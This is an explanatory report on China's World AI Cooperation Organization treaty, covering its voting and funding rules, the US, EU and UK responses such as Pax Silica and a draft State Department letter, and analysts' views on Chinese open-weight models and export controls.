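# Western and Global South Responses to China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the World AI Cooperation Organization

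## What China proposed and what the WAICO treaty sets up

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body initiated by China. Governments began signing its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Its declared aims are to widen access to AI, align national AI rules and technical standards more closely, and address AI's risks jointly. By November 2026 it had 38 signatories, most of them in the Global South, a loose political term for the developing and emerging countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union had not joined.

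The Chinese government describes WAICO as a response to the Global South's demand for a share in AI, while critics see it as a way to spread Chinese standards and influence. How well either description fits depends partly on the powers the treaty gives the organization, which are modest.

### From principles to a treaty

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing summit for partners in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative is a short statement of principles with no legal force. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that two of these principles laid the groundwork for WAICO: respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI, and the development of AI as a global public good under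 the United Nations. Under the sovereignty principle, suppliers of AI to other countries should obey those countries' laws and should not use the technology to meddle in their politics. China also called for risk-based testing and a stronger voice for developing countries, and it objected to exclusive blocs, technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI.

That objection is clearly aimed at export controls, which are government limits on selling or transferring technology abroad. In this dispute, the term mostly means US limits on advanced AI chips going to China. The controls now cover third countries too. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026* (2026), a reporter describes a US rule of 16 October 2026 that requires a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand,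 Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, where Washington sees a raised risk that chips will end up in China. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil had signed the WAICO agreement in July. Guo called the rule "economic coercion" and an abuse of national security as a justification.

Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal for an organization on 26 July 2025 at Shanghai's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC). According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), he presented it as part of an effort to make AI development and governance open, inclusive and equitable. The government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan (hereafter "China's action plan") at the same event. The plan is broader and more practical than the 2023 principles. Many of its thirteen points concern the means of building and using AI, including digital infrastructure, data, energy,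 open innovation, uses in industry and early adoption by public bodies. One point deals with safety governance and another with common standards. Another commits China to carrying out the Global Digital Compact, which UN members agreed in 2024.

China's action plan also includes capacity building, a term Chinese officials use in almost everything they say about WAICO. It means training, equipment and technical help that enable a country to use and govern AI itself. SESEC divides WAICO's capacity building into policy exchanges, technological cooperation, staff training and joint research, so it could range from a week of seminars for regulators to a shared laboratory.

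Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) places this appearance in the run-up to the founding. In June 2026, Chinese officials announced at the launch of a white paper on global governance that they were speeding up preparations. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), they said they were responding to the Global South's call to bridge the "digital and intelligent divide", the gap between countries that have computing and AI and countries that lack them.

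Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists UN Secretary-General António Guterres among those present. Xi announced the organization at WAIC the next day. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, quotes Guterres calling WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. The headline's use of "first" is debatable, since the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, now tied to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, had already brought governments together on AI. That partnership has no treaty, however, and SESEC describes WAICO as its counterpart for developing countries.

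Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam added their signatures on 31 July, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and the total stood at 38 by early November.

### Signed, but short of entry into force

The Chinese government calls every signatory a founding member, but signing legally indicates only that a state intends to join. A state binds itself to the WAICO agreement by ratifying it, and under Article 15 the agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

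China supplied the first ratification. On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which approves treaties in China, passed a one-sentence decision to ratify. Beijing Daily published the text as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Asked about the decision three days later, Guo said that China was "taking the lead to ratify", which showed its commitment to "getting the organization up and running" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*, 2026). He named no other state that had ratified.

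On 9 November the agreement was at least two ratifications short, and WAICO did not yet exist as a legal person, despite the ceremonies in July. It is unclear whether any other signatory has ratified since. Even after its parliament approves, a state normally has to deposit a formal instrument with the treaty's depositary to complete ratification. After the signing, SESEC described the organization's leadership and governance as unfinished.

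### Purposes, functions and organs

The closest legal reading of the agreement so far comes from Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, who goes through its main articles in a commentary. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes:

- to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way and make it available to all
- to expand international cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI development
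- to narrow the AI divide by making technologies and services more accessible
- to address risks collectively and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy

Article 3 limits WAICO's work to civilian AI, so autonomous weapons, military targeting and intelligence uses fall outside its remit. The UN General Assembly has passed separate resolutions on military AI.

The same article lists the organization's functions, which Magliveras remarks overlap with its purposes. WAICO is to run a platform that matches supply with demand among its members, so that a ministry that needs, for example, a crop-disease system can find a government or firm that offers one. It is to support capacity building, align members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and promote interoperability, so that systems from different suppliers work together. It is also to encourage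 joint scientific work and an open-source ecosystem, promote global AI governance and its convergence with the UN process, and cooperate with other international organizations.

In practice, "open-source" will probably mean mainly open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A government can run such a model on its own machines without the developer's permission, though it still needs the chips. Under the strict definition of open-source, developers must release more than the weights, such as the code and information about the training data, which many of them withhold.

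Aligning rules and standards is WAICO's most politically significant function. Common technical standards can determine whose products fit a market for years, and the agreement does not specify whose standards members will align with. Matching buyers with sellers, by contrast, does not change any country's laws.

WAICO's two organs are a Council of the member states, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council meets in plenary session every year and elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Magliveras finds no detail on the chairperson's powers and presumes that the Council's rules of procedure will define them. The Council may also set up subsidiary bodies and working groups and, according to SESEC, admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers.

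### How the Council would vote

Under Article 7, members normally decide by consensus, which in diplomatic usage means that nobody formally objects. A session requires two-thirds of all members to be present. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

Magliveras calculates that in an organization of the 29 original signatories, the votes of any 13 would carry a decision. That figure is slightly too low. A session needs two-thirds of the members, which rounds up to 20, and if all 20 vote, a draft needs two-thirds of their votes, which rounds up to 14. Thirteen votes are enough if one of the 20 abstains, on the usual reading that a member who abstains is present but not voting. The UN General Assembly counts this way, but WAICO's own rules of procedure could differ. The threshold also rises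 when more members vote. If all 29 attend and vote, a draft needs 20 votes, and ten opponents can block it.

When only three states have ratified, the quorum is two. If both members present vote, both must vote yes to reach the two-thirds majority. Magliveras also warns that a single vote could decide at this stage, but one vote could carry a draft only if the other member abstained. A vote would then be unlikely, since a member willing to abstain could instead let the consensus stand.

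| Members | Quorum | Votes needed: bare quorum, all vote | Votes needed: bare quorum, one abstains | Votes needed: all members attend and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 13 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 17 | 26 |

The larger worry remains despite the correction. If WAICO had only three members, two states could make decisions in the name of a world organization, and Magliveras is right that this would amount to a bilateral arrangement. He expects that the founders chose the lowest practicable threshold to guarantee an early start and are counting on the other signatories to ratify soon. Those signatories have no obligation to do so. He thinks WAICO's future will be "in the balance" if membership stays low.

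The Council has yet to adopt its rules of procedure, its financial regulations and the scale of members' contributions. If the agreement takes effect with three members, those three could adopt all of these, by consensus or by two votes to one, before the other 35 signatories have a vote. China ratified first, so it would be one of the three. Later members could try to change these decisions, but they would need two-thirds of the votes or a consensus that included the states satisfied with them.

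Magliveras describes neither a veto nor weighted votes, so in a Council with more members, China could lose a contested vote like any other member. Any advantage it has as founder and host must come from something other than the voting rule.

### Money, entry and exit

Under Article 9, members pay annual contributions on a scale that draws on their classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The postal union has ten contribution classes, plus an extra one for the least developed countries. Each class is assigned a number of units, and a country's contribution depends on its share of the total. WAICO's Council may also consider a member's level of development and capacity to pay. Magliveras cannot see why the drafters chose this model. Perhaps a ready-made scale spared them a negotiation over shares. The treaty sets no amounts, so it is not yet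 possible to tell how much of the budget China would pay.

In addition to members' dues, WAICO may accept contributions from governments, international organizations, companies, individuals and other entities, provided that the Council approves them and they do not distort the organization's purposes or functions. An AI company could therefore help fund a body that aligns AI standards, with the Council's own judgement as the safeguard against undue influence. WAICO may also keep "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services to members and outsiders.

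Membership is open to every state, though the Council must approve each application. Article 10 sets no criteria for a country's political system, AI laws or technical level. A member can withdraw under Article 17 by giving at least a year's written notice, but it still owes any unpaid contributions.

### No inspectors and no binding safety rules

Neither Magliveras nor SESEC describes any duty on members to test AI systems, restrict dangerous ones or report accidents, and neither mentions inspections, penalties or a court. Their silence does not prove that the treaty lacks such provisions, but WAICO's listed functions, which are to match, coordinate, encourage and share, support that reading. Risk appears among its purposes, but none of the listed functions lets it check whether developers have addressed risk. A government that joins takes on a budget contribution and gains a seat in discussions,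 and its domestic AI law does not change.

Magliveras nonetheless thinks WAICO could eventually make law. In his view, the UN has produced little of substance on AI regulation. In August 2025, the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, but neither can make binding law. He thinks WAICO could adopt binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. If it did, he argues, the UN could hardly leave it out of the dialogue, and WAICO's work would become a cornerstone of any later UN instrument.

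The argument depends on its first step, but Magliveras points to no article that lets the Council impose AI rules on members, and a two-thirds vote to adopt a guideline does not by itself make it law in the countries that voted against it. Members seem more likely to copy WAICO's standards into their own law voluntarily, because the standards are convenient or because the equipment and training come with them.

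## How the US, EU and UK governments responded

The US government settled its general position before China proposed WAICO. The Trump administration published its AI strategy, the US AI Action Plan, on 23 July 2025, three days before Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in Shanghai. In the plan, the administration instructed its diplomats to resist Chinese influence in international bodies, and most of what Washington has done since builds on that instruction. EU and UK officials have said little publicly about WAICO, and their positions show mainly in what they have and have not signed.

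### Two plans in one week

China published its own action plan on the day of Li's announcement. The two plans compare as follows:

| | US AI Action Plan | China's action plan |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Win a race for dominance in AI and spread American systems and standards | Develop AI as a public good through "global solidarity" |
| Role of the UN | One of several bodies with too many unwelcome proposals on AI | The "main channel" for digital governance |
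| Exports of technology | Sell complete AI packages to allies, tighten controls against adversaries | Reduce technology barriers, share "non-sensitive" resources |
| Safety | US agencies test advanced models for national security risks | Countries share risk information and work towards a common framework |
| Developing countries | No separate treatment | Infrastructure, training, joint laboratories and datasets |

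The US and Chinese plans are introduced with different aims. On the White House's page for *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration describes a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence". The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opens by calling AI "an international public good that benefits humanity".

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in full as an unofficial copy from AGORA, covers international bodies in a short passage headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The administration lists the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and two bodies that coordinate telecommunications and internet addresses. It says too many of their AI efforts favour burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or reflect the work of "Chinese companies attempting to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance".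 The State and Commerce Departments are to use the US position in such bodies to argue for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

That remedy works only in organizations where the United States has a seat, and it has none in WAICO. To limit WAICO's influence without joining, Washington would have to sway the countries that might join.

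The administration both promotes and restricts AI exports. The Commerce Department is to collect proposals from groups of companies for "full-stack" packages of hardware, models, software, applications and standards. Federal lenders and trade agencies then help close deals that meet US security requirements. Officials are also to explore using location checks on advanced chips to make sure they are not in countries of concern, and to develop new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. The administration wants allies to copy US controls and not to "backfill", which means selling China what American firms may not. If allies backfill, it suggests using tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology.

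*Reading between the lines*, from the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, welcomes the US plan's attention to Chinese influence but objects that the plan treats partners largely as customers or as obstacles to bring into compliance. Another Atlantic Council analysis points out that broad export controls limit the same packages Washington wants to sell.

China's support for open technology exports is limited. Its action plan promises to "reduce and remove technology barriers", but it supports the open flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources", and each government can decide for itself what is sensitive. By August 2026 Beijing was weighing restrictions on overseas access to some leading Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, a South African news site.

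The US plan also addresses safety, in more specific terms than China's action plan. It directs federal agencies to test whether the most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it requires laboratories that receive federal money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers. China's plan covers more topics in more general terms, including risk assessment, graded management, emergency response and ways of tracing misuse. The main disagreement is over who should do this work. The American tests are national, and Washington can share or withhold the results, whereas China proposes an international framework and platforms on which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments.

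The US and Chinese plans differ most on developing countries. China's action plan devotes one point to capacity building and in another promises to help the Global South gain real access to AI. The international part of the US plan does not mention developing countries as a group. It offers the American package to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" and warns that countries that cannot get it will turn to rivals.

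### From rejection to a rival offer

The first public test came at the United Nations in September 2025. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the United States voiced its opposition in the Security Council on 24 September, the day before the UN launched its Global Dialogue. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Axios (2025) concluded that if AI disasters happen, the United States may not be part of any global agreement on dealing with them.

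Kratsios repeated the rejection at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, but this time he also made an offer. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He said that international forums such as the Global Dialogue maintain "a general atmosphere of fear", and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

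He then turned to sovereignty, arguing that no country can build every layer of AI technology on its own, so a government that waits for self-sufficiency will fall behind. He said governments should instead buy the best components now, keep control of their data and infrastructure, and let their own companies catch up. American firms, he said, can supply such infrastructure without tying customers to them: "They build it; it's yours."

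Much of the speech concerned the countries that the US plan had left out seven months earlier. Kratsios said they faced two extra barriers, a lack of money and a lack of technical skill, and announced programmes to address both. Several US agencies, including the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, would help finance purchases of American AI, alongside a new World Bank fund. A Tech Prosperity Corps, part of the Peace Corps, would send volunteers to help run AI in public services such as health, education and agriculture. A National Champions Initiative would include local companies in the American package.

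This is close to what China calls capacity building, though Kratsios did not use the term. The US and China now offer developing countries similar things, and both describe the result as sovereignty. The American offer works through purchases and bilateral deals, while China's would add WAICO, a standing organization in which recipients have votes.

Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for a privacy professionals' association, reports that 78 companies had applied to the US Commerce Department's export programme by July 2026. He also cites Politico's reporting that results were below expectations and that many of the largest AI companies doubted government help would raise their foreign sales.

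The administration had also damaged its own pitch. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic, one of the leading US developers, to cut off foreign access to its latest models, and later reversed the order. A commentary from Brookings, another Washington think tank, argues that the government can hardly export the full American package while refusing the best models to every foreigner. The brief episode bears directly on Kratsios's promise, because it showed that a customer may own a data centre and still lose the model that runs in it. Open-weight models, which China promotes through WAICO, avoid that risk.

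### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

The United States has also built its own coalition. In December 2025, it launched Pax Silica with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel to secure the supply chains behind AI. ITIF (2026), a US technology policy think tank, says the coalition covers critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, and counts 25 signatories by August 2026.

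Pax Silica's membership extends beyond the West. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists India, the Philippines, Argentina, Costa Rica, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates among its members in June. Zweifel-Keegan suggests that WAICO looks like a response to Pax Silica, but Li proposed WAICO about five months before Pax Silica began, so the proposal itself cannot have been a response to Pax Silica's launch.

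The group's founding declaration is non-binding. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, finds no new semiconductor policy in it. The paper interprets the declaration mainly as a signal, since the US already had export controls, subsidies and mining agreements with many of the same countries. Some projects have followed, and Zweifel-Keegan mentions a "Pax Pass" that speeds related shipments through the Panama Canal and a large manufacturing hub under construction in the Philippines.

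Membership does not seem to exempt a country from US controls. Singapore was a founding signatory, but the US chip-licensing rule of October 2026 covers it.

At a Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, the US government won support for the AI Opportunity Statement from a group larger than Pax Silica's membership. *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that 35 "countries and regions" signed it. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) gives the same figure and reports that Pax Silica had 22 members by then.

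The statement, officially titled *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is about a page long. The signatories support regulation that favours innovation, plan joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and hope to attract private investment into data centres and models. They will also "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack". The statement expresses its aims as intentions, using the verbs "aim", "seek" and "endeavour". It does not mention China or WAICO, or include a promise to stay out of other organizations.

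### The draft letter

The State Department later drafted a letter that would add such a condition. Reuters reviewed an undated internal draft and reported on it in August 2026, a month after the first governments signed the WAICO agreement. In the draft, the department urges the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement to "choose deliberately" and writes that Pax Silica is a commitment that a country cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft does not name China, but a US official told Reuters that it was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways".

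The official, who spoke anonymously, argued that a country cannot credibly be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while signing up for a Chinese initiative with a competing vision. This argument has some merit where partners share sensitive information or coordinate export controls. It is less persuasive for a government that joins WAICO for training courses, or that has signed only a brief statement of shared aspirations with Washington.

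The letter's warning also concerns the Pax Silica Declaration, which only about 25 of the 35 recipients had signed. A signatory that Washington excluded would lose access to the group's shared investment opportunities in AI projects. The other ten or so have only agreed with the United States on a "common purpose" and a "shared vision", as Reuters puts it, so they would lose little beyond their standing with Washington and perhaps a later place in Pax Silica. Reuters mentions no threat to withhold chips or impose tariffs, but Washington could do either, and a government deciding about WAICO would probably keep that in mind.

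At the time of the report, Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups. The letter would therefore have forced only Kazakhstan to choose immediately, and its main effect would have been to deter other governments from joining both.

In response, China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that China opposes politicising trade and technology, and that doing so "will only stifle global AI advances". On 19 August the Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that every country "has the right to choose its partners", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026). He added that China did not want to take sides or form camps over AI, and called for respect for each country's digital sovereignty. WAICO's open membership is consistent with this position, which also suits China because the countries it hopes to recruit often have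 closer technological ties with the United States and would be reluctant to give them up.

The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". It is unclear whether the department sent the letter, in that form or any other. The draft is good evidence of what officials were considering in August 2026, but weaker evidence of US policy since then.

Washington objects to international bodies, but it has planned direct talks with Beijing. In July 2026, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Шанхайская симфония* that the two governments would hold high-level consultations in September on common approaches to the safety of the most advanced models. These would be the first talks of this kind between the two countries' agencies under President Trump. It is unclear whether they took place on schedule or produced an agreement. The plan shows that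 the administration distinguishes between bargaining with China over shared dangers and accepting rules from an organization that China helped to create.

### The European Union

CHOICE's *China-US Algorithmic Cold War and Europe's Strategic Dilemma* notes that no EU member state signed the WAICO agreement. The EU institutions have said little publicly to confirm that this was a common European decision.

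The clearest official act came three weeks before the ceremony in Shanghai, when the Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration on behalf of the whole EU. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives three reasons for signing: secure silicon supply chains, new opportunities for European business and the EU's own "tech sovereignty". It does not mention China or WAICO. The National also lists Germany, Greece, Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands as Pax Silica members. If the State Department did send its letter, these governments would have had nothing to give up.

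European governments' shared absence from WAICO is more notable because they disagree on much else about China. *Fragmented Europe* (2026), a study by ETNC, a network of European think tanks, finds that the EU has moved from openness towards "de-risking", or reducing its dependence on China in strategic sectors, but that national governments are poorly aligned on how to do it. Even Hungary, whose approach the network sums up as "engagement over caution", did not sign. *Fragmented Europe* also predicts that Brussels will take a harder line, while US policies make it more difficult for Europe to reduce its vulnerabilities.

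Europe instead offers mostly law and investment at home. The EU's AI Act, its general law on AI, began to impose transparency duties in August 2026, and some of the rules for high-risk systems follow in 2027 and 2028. In June 2026 the Commission also adopted a Technological Sovereignty Package, with proposals on chips, cloud computing and AI, and a strategy for open-source software. These measures may eventually make Europe a stronger supplier, but they do not give a ministry in Africa or Central Asia the computing or training that it could seek through WAICO or from Washington.

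Europe's closest treaty counterpart to WAICO is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization separate from the EU. Parties to the convention promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, a more demanding commitment than anything in WAICO's listed functions. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, then under President Biden, signed on the first day.

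Georgia signed that convention on the same day and has since signed the WAICO agreement, as has Serbia. Both are candidates for EU membership, and the EU expects candidates to move gradually towards its laws and foreign policy. Signing the WAICO agreement does not break any obvious rule, and the EU has no well-known common position on WAICO that it would contradict.

A conflict could arise later if WAICO adopts technical standards that differ from those under the AI Act. Serbia would have to apply the AI Act on joining the EU and could not follow a WAICO standard that contradicted it. The question is more distant for Georgia, whose government announced in November 2024 that it would not pursue accession talks until the end of 2028. For now, the two signatures mainly show that the prospect of EU membership did not keep either government out of a Chinese-led body.

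### The United Kingdom

The British government has also said little about WAICO, so its position must be inferred mostly from its choices. It was a founding signatory of Pax Silica and did not sign in Shanghai. ETNC reports that security concerns and domestic political pressure have increasingly constrained Britain's long collaboration with China in science and technology. These constraints make British membership of WAICO unlikely, but this is the judgement of researchers and does not explain the government's decision.

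Britain has its own proposal for international rules. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office, reports that on 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

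Burnham did not present the compact as an answer to WAICO, but it would provide for disclosure and independent checks, which WAICO's listed functions lack. The G20 includes both the United States and China, along with Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, which have all signed the WAICO agreement. A government could therefore support the compact without choosing between the American and Chinese groups.

The same membership makes agreement difficult. The G20 works by consensus, and the US AI Action Plan lists it among the bodies whose AI proposals Washington considers inadequate. Burnham would need the US administration, which "totally" rejects global governance of AI, to accept at least some shared principles. China might find principles easier to accept than outside checks on its developers. Britain has no dedicated AI law to offer as a model, and Burnham has indicated that international principles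 should come before one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

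## How analysts think WAICO could work: influence, cooperation or little effect

Analysts have said more than Western governments have about what WAICO might do, but all of them wrote before the organization could begin work. They base their arguments on China's record in other bodies, the popularity of its AI models and Xi's speech at WAIC on 17 July 2026. A few wrote before the July signing, and parts of their analysis are now out of date.

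### From Shanghai to the UN

In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, published by the Carnegie Endowment two months before the signing, Basu (2026) expects China to build a preliminary consensus inside WAICO and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN. Governments that had already agreed on a text in Shanghai would arrive in New York or Geneva with a draft and a bloc of votes.

China has done something similar without WAICO. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution linking AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. According to Basu, the resolution came from a "Group of Friends" co-chaired by China and Zambia and made up of eighty countries and UN entities.

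Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 describes a slower version of the same route in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments that the Slovak think tank CEIAS published after the signing. Caster thinks WAICO could work without replacing any existing forum if its meetings and courses made China's approach seem normal to officials, who would then promote it in more influential places. That approach rests on "cyber sovereignty", under which each state controls its own part of the internet with little restraint from human rights law. Caster adds that China prefers UN processes where governments negotiate to those, such as the Internet Governance Forum, that also include companies, engineers and civil society.

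The 38 signatories make up about a fifth of the UN's 193 members, so they could not win a contested vote alone even if they all voted together. WAICO's main addition to the Group of Friends would be a permanent secretariat and a yearly meeting.

Basu also gives reasons to doubt that members would follow China's lead. Developing countries pick and choose among Chinese AI products, and a decade of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy has not won them over wholesale to a state-controlled internet. Basu wrote in May that these countries had not backed the institutions Beijing proposed, but many of them did in July. Basu's doubt still applies, because a government that signs up for AI cooperation has not agreed to vote with China on online speech. Tom Abram, a French researcher on Chinese foreign policy, says that despite its resources, Beijing still struggles to exert influence in some of the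 main arenas of AI governance. He made the comment in ISDP's *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), an interview dated the day before the signing.

### Cheap models, training and the standards that follow

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls WAICO "a pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack", meaning its full set of hardware and software. Schaefer was writing in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of specialists that followed the July events.

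A ministry might send staff to a course that uses Chinese models. They would then go home and build a service on the model they know, which costs little or nothing to obtain. Later suppliers would have to work with that service, so its data formats and testing methods would become the local norm. By the time WAICO proposed a common standard, its members would already be using the Chinese one. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, expects norms to spread more in this way than through documents. Abram says scholars call this the "Beijing effect", and he thinks companies' commercial interests drive it more than state direction does.

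Chinese models have spread. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (August 2026) cites a count of nearly one billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models. It also points to Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released just before WAIC. Kimi K3 ranked in the top three on one index of model performance at the time and cost far less to run than the leading US models. The think tank argues that Beijing's bid to lead on governance would lack traction without such models.

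It is less certain that the popularity of Chinese models will spread Chinese standards. Download counts include copies that a developer tries once and deletes. Open weights also give the supplier less control, since a government can retrain the model or replace it with another. Basu warns that a Chinese model, wherever it runs, might censor material on topics such as the right to protest. Local developers can try to remove this censorship by retraining an open-weight model, but they have much less control over a model they use through a Chinese company's website.

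However, few governments could run the largest models themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes even if compressed to half a byte each. Storing them would fill the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips, and serving users would require more. Many governments would have to choose a smaller model or rent access from a company that can change its terms. China's influence may therefore depend more on who owns the data centres than on who publishes the weights.

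Schaefer is unsure that the plan will work, because China's earlier technology governance bodies have not been especially successful. But Schaefer thinks this offer is more attractive than most, since many developing countries cannot afford the best US models and are wary of rules made in institutions they did not build. Schaefer wanted a broader range of countries to sign before believing in the plan. Nine more countries have signed since the ceremony, but no major Western government has.

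### An answer to US export controls

PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese institute's analysis that contrasts WAICO with a US approach built on export controls and exclusive blocs. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, similarly describes Washington as protecting its lead by controlling key technologies with its allies, while Beijing relies on open models, low prices, infrastructure and ties with the Global South. On this reading, WAICO helps China cope with controls it cannot lift. Foreign customers provide revenue for Chinese companies, and governments that use Chinese AI have a reason to object when Washington tries to restrict it.

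*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues), a collection from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, provides good evidence for the motive. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the center, found that export controls and company blacklists had replaced tariffs as his Chinese contacts' main grievance. Their most frequent request was for Washington to take companies such as Alibaba and Tencent off its lists. They also wanted access to TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

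WAICO can soften the commercial effects of export controls, but it cannot relieve China's shortage of chips. Graylin reports that Chinese developers still train their best models largely on foreign hardware, which they access through partners outside China. An organization of mostly developing countries cannot replace that supply.

Chinese users pay little for text models, according to Graylin, and demand from abroad has become the Chinese labs' "growth engine". Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, doubts in her comment for CEIAS that foreign demand will produce lasting profits. Companies can't charge much extra for a model that anyone can run, so Chinese labs could win users worldwide and still lack the money to keep competing. State support might make up the shortfall. Graylin describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and says its valuation rests partly on the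 expectation that the state will underwrite it.

Xi also appealed for sympathy in his speech, saying that AI should not be a "solo performance by a single country". Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*, reads this as a pointed reference to the United States. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina observes that officials in Washington will dismiss such lines but are not the intended audience. Most countries have no leading AI lab and some reason to fear exclusion. Costigan also doubts that China would put its promises of diversity above its own politics, and gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on local data to depend less on Chinese models, a project Beijing would hardly support.

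### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026, the date of the latest US chip-licensing rule, the Chinese government proposed new export controls. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a notice from the commerce and science ministries, lists 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to add to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The ministries took comments until 15 November, but companies had to start registering transfers of the listed technologies immediately.

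In a question-and-answer statement the same day, the commerce ministry explained how the draft would treat different ways of supplying AI abroad:

| How AI technology reaches a foreign user | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or programming interface, or in a light version on a local device | Outside the controls on models |
| Through open-source releases or academic papers that are already public | Outside the controls |
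| Through a new open-source release of restricted technology | Automatic licence |
| Through a restricted model in a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Through a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers | Subject to export controls |
| As technology for AI that writes and alters malicious code | Banned |

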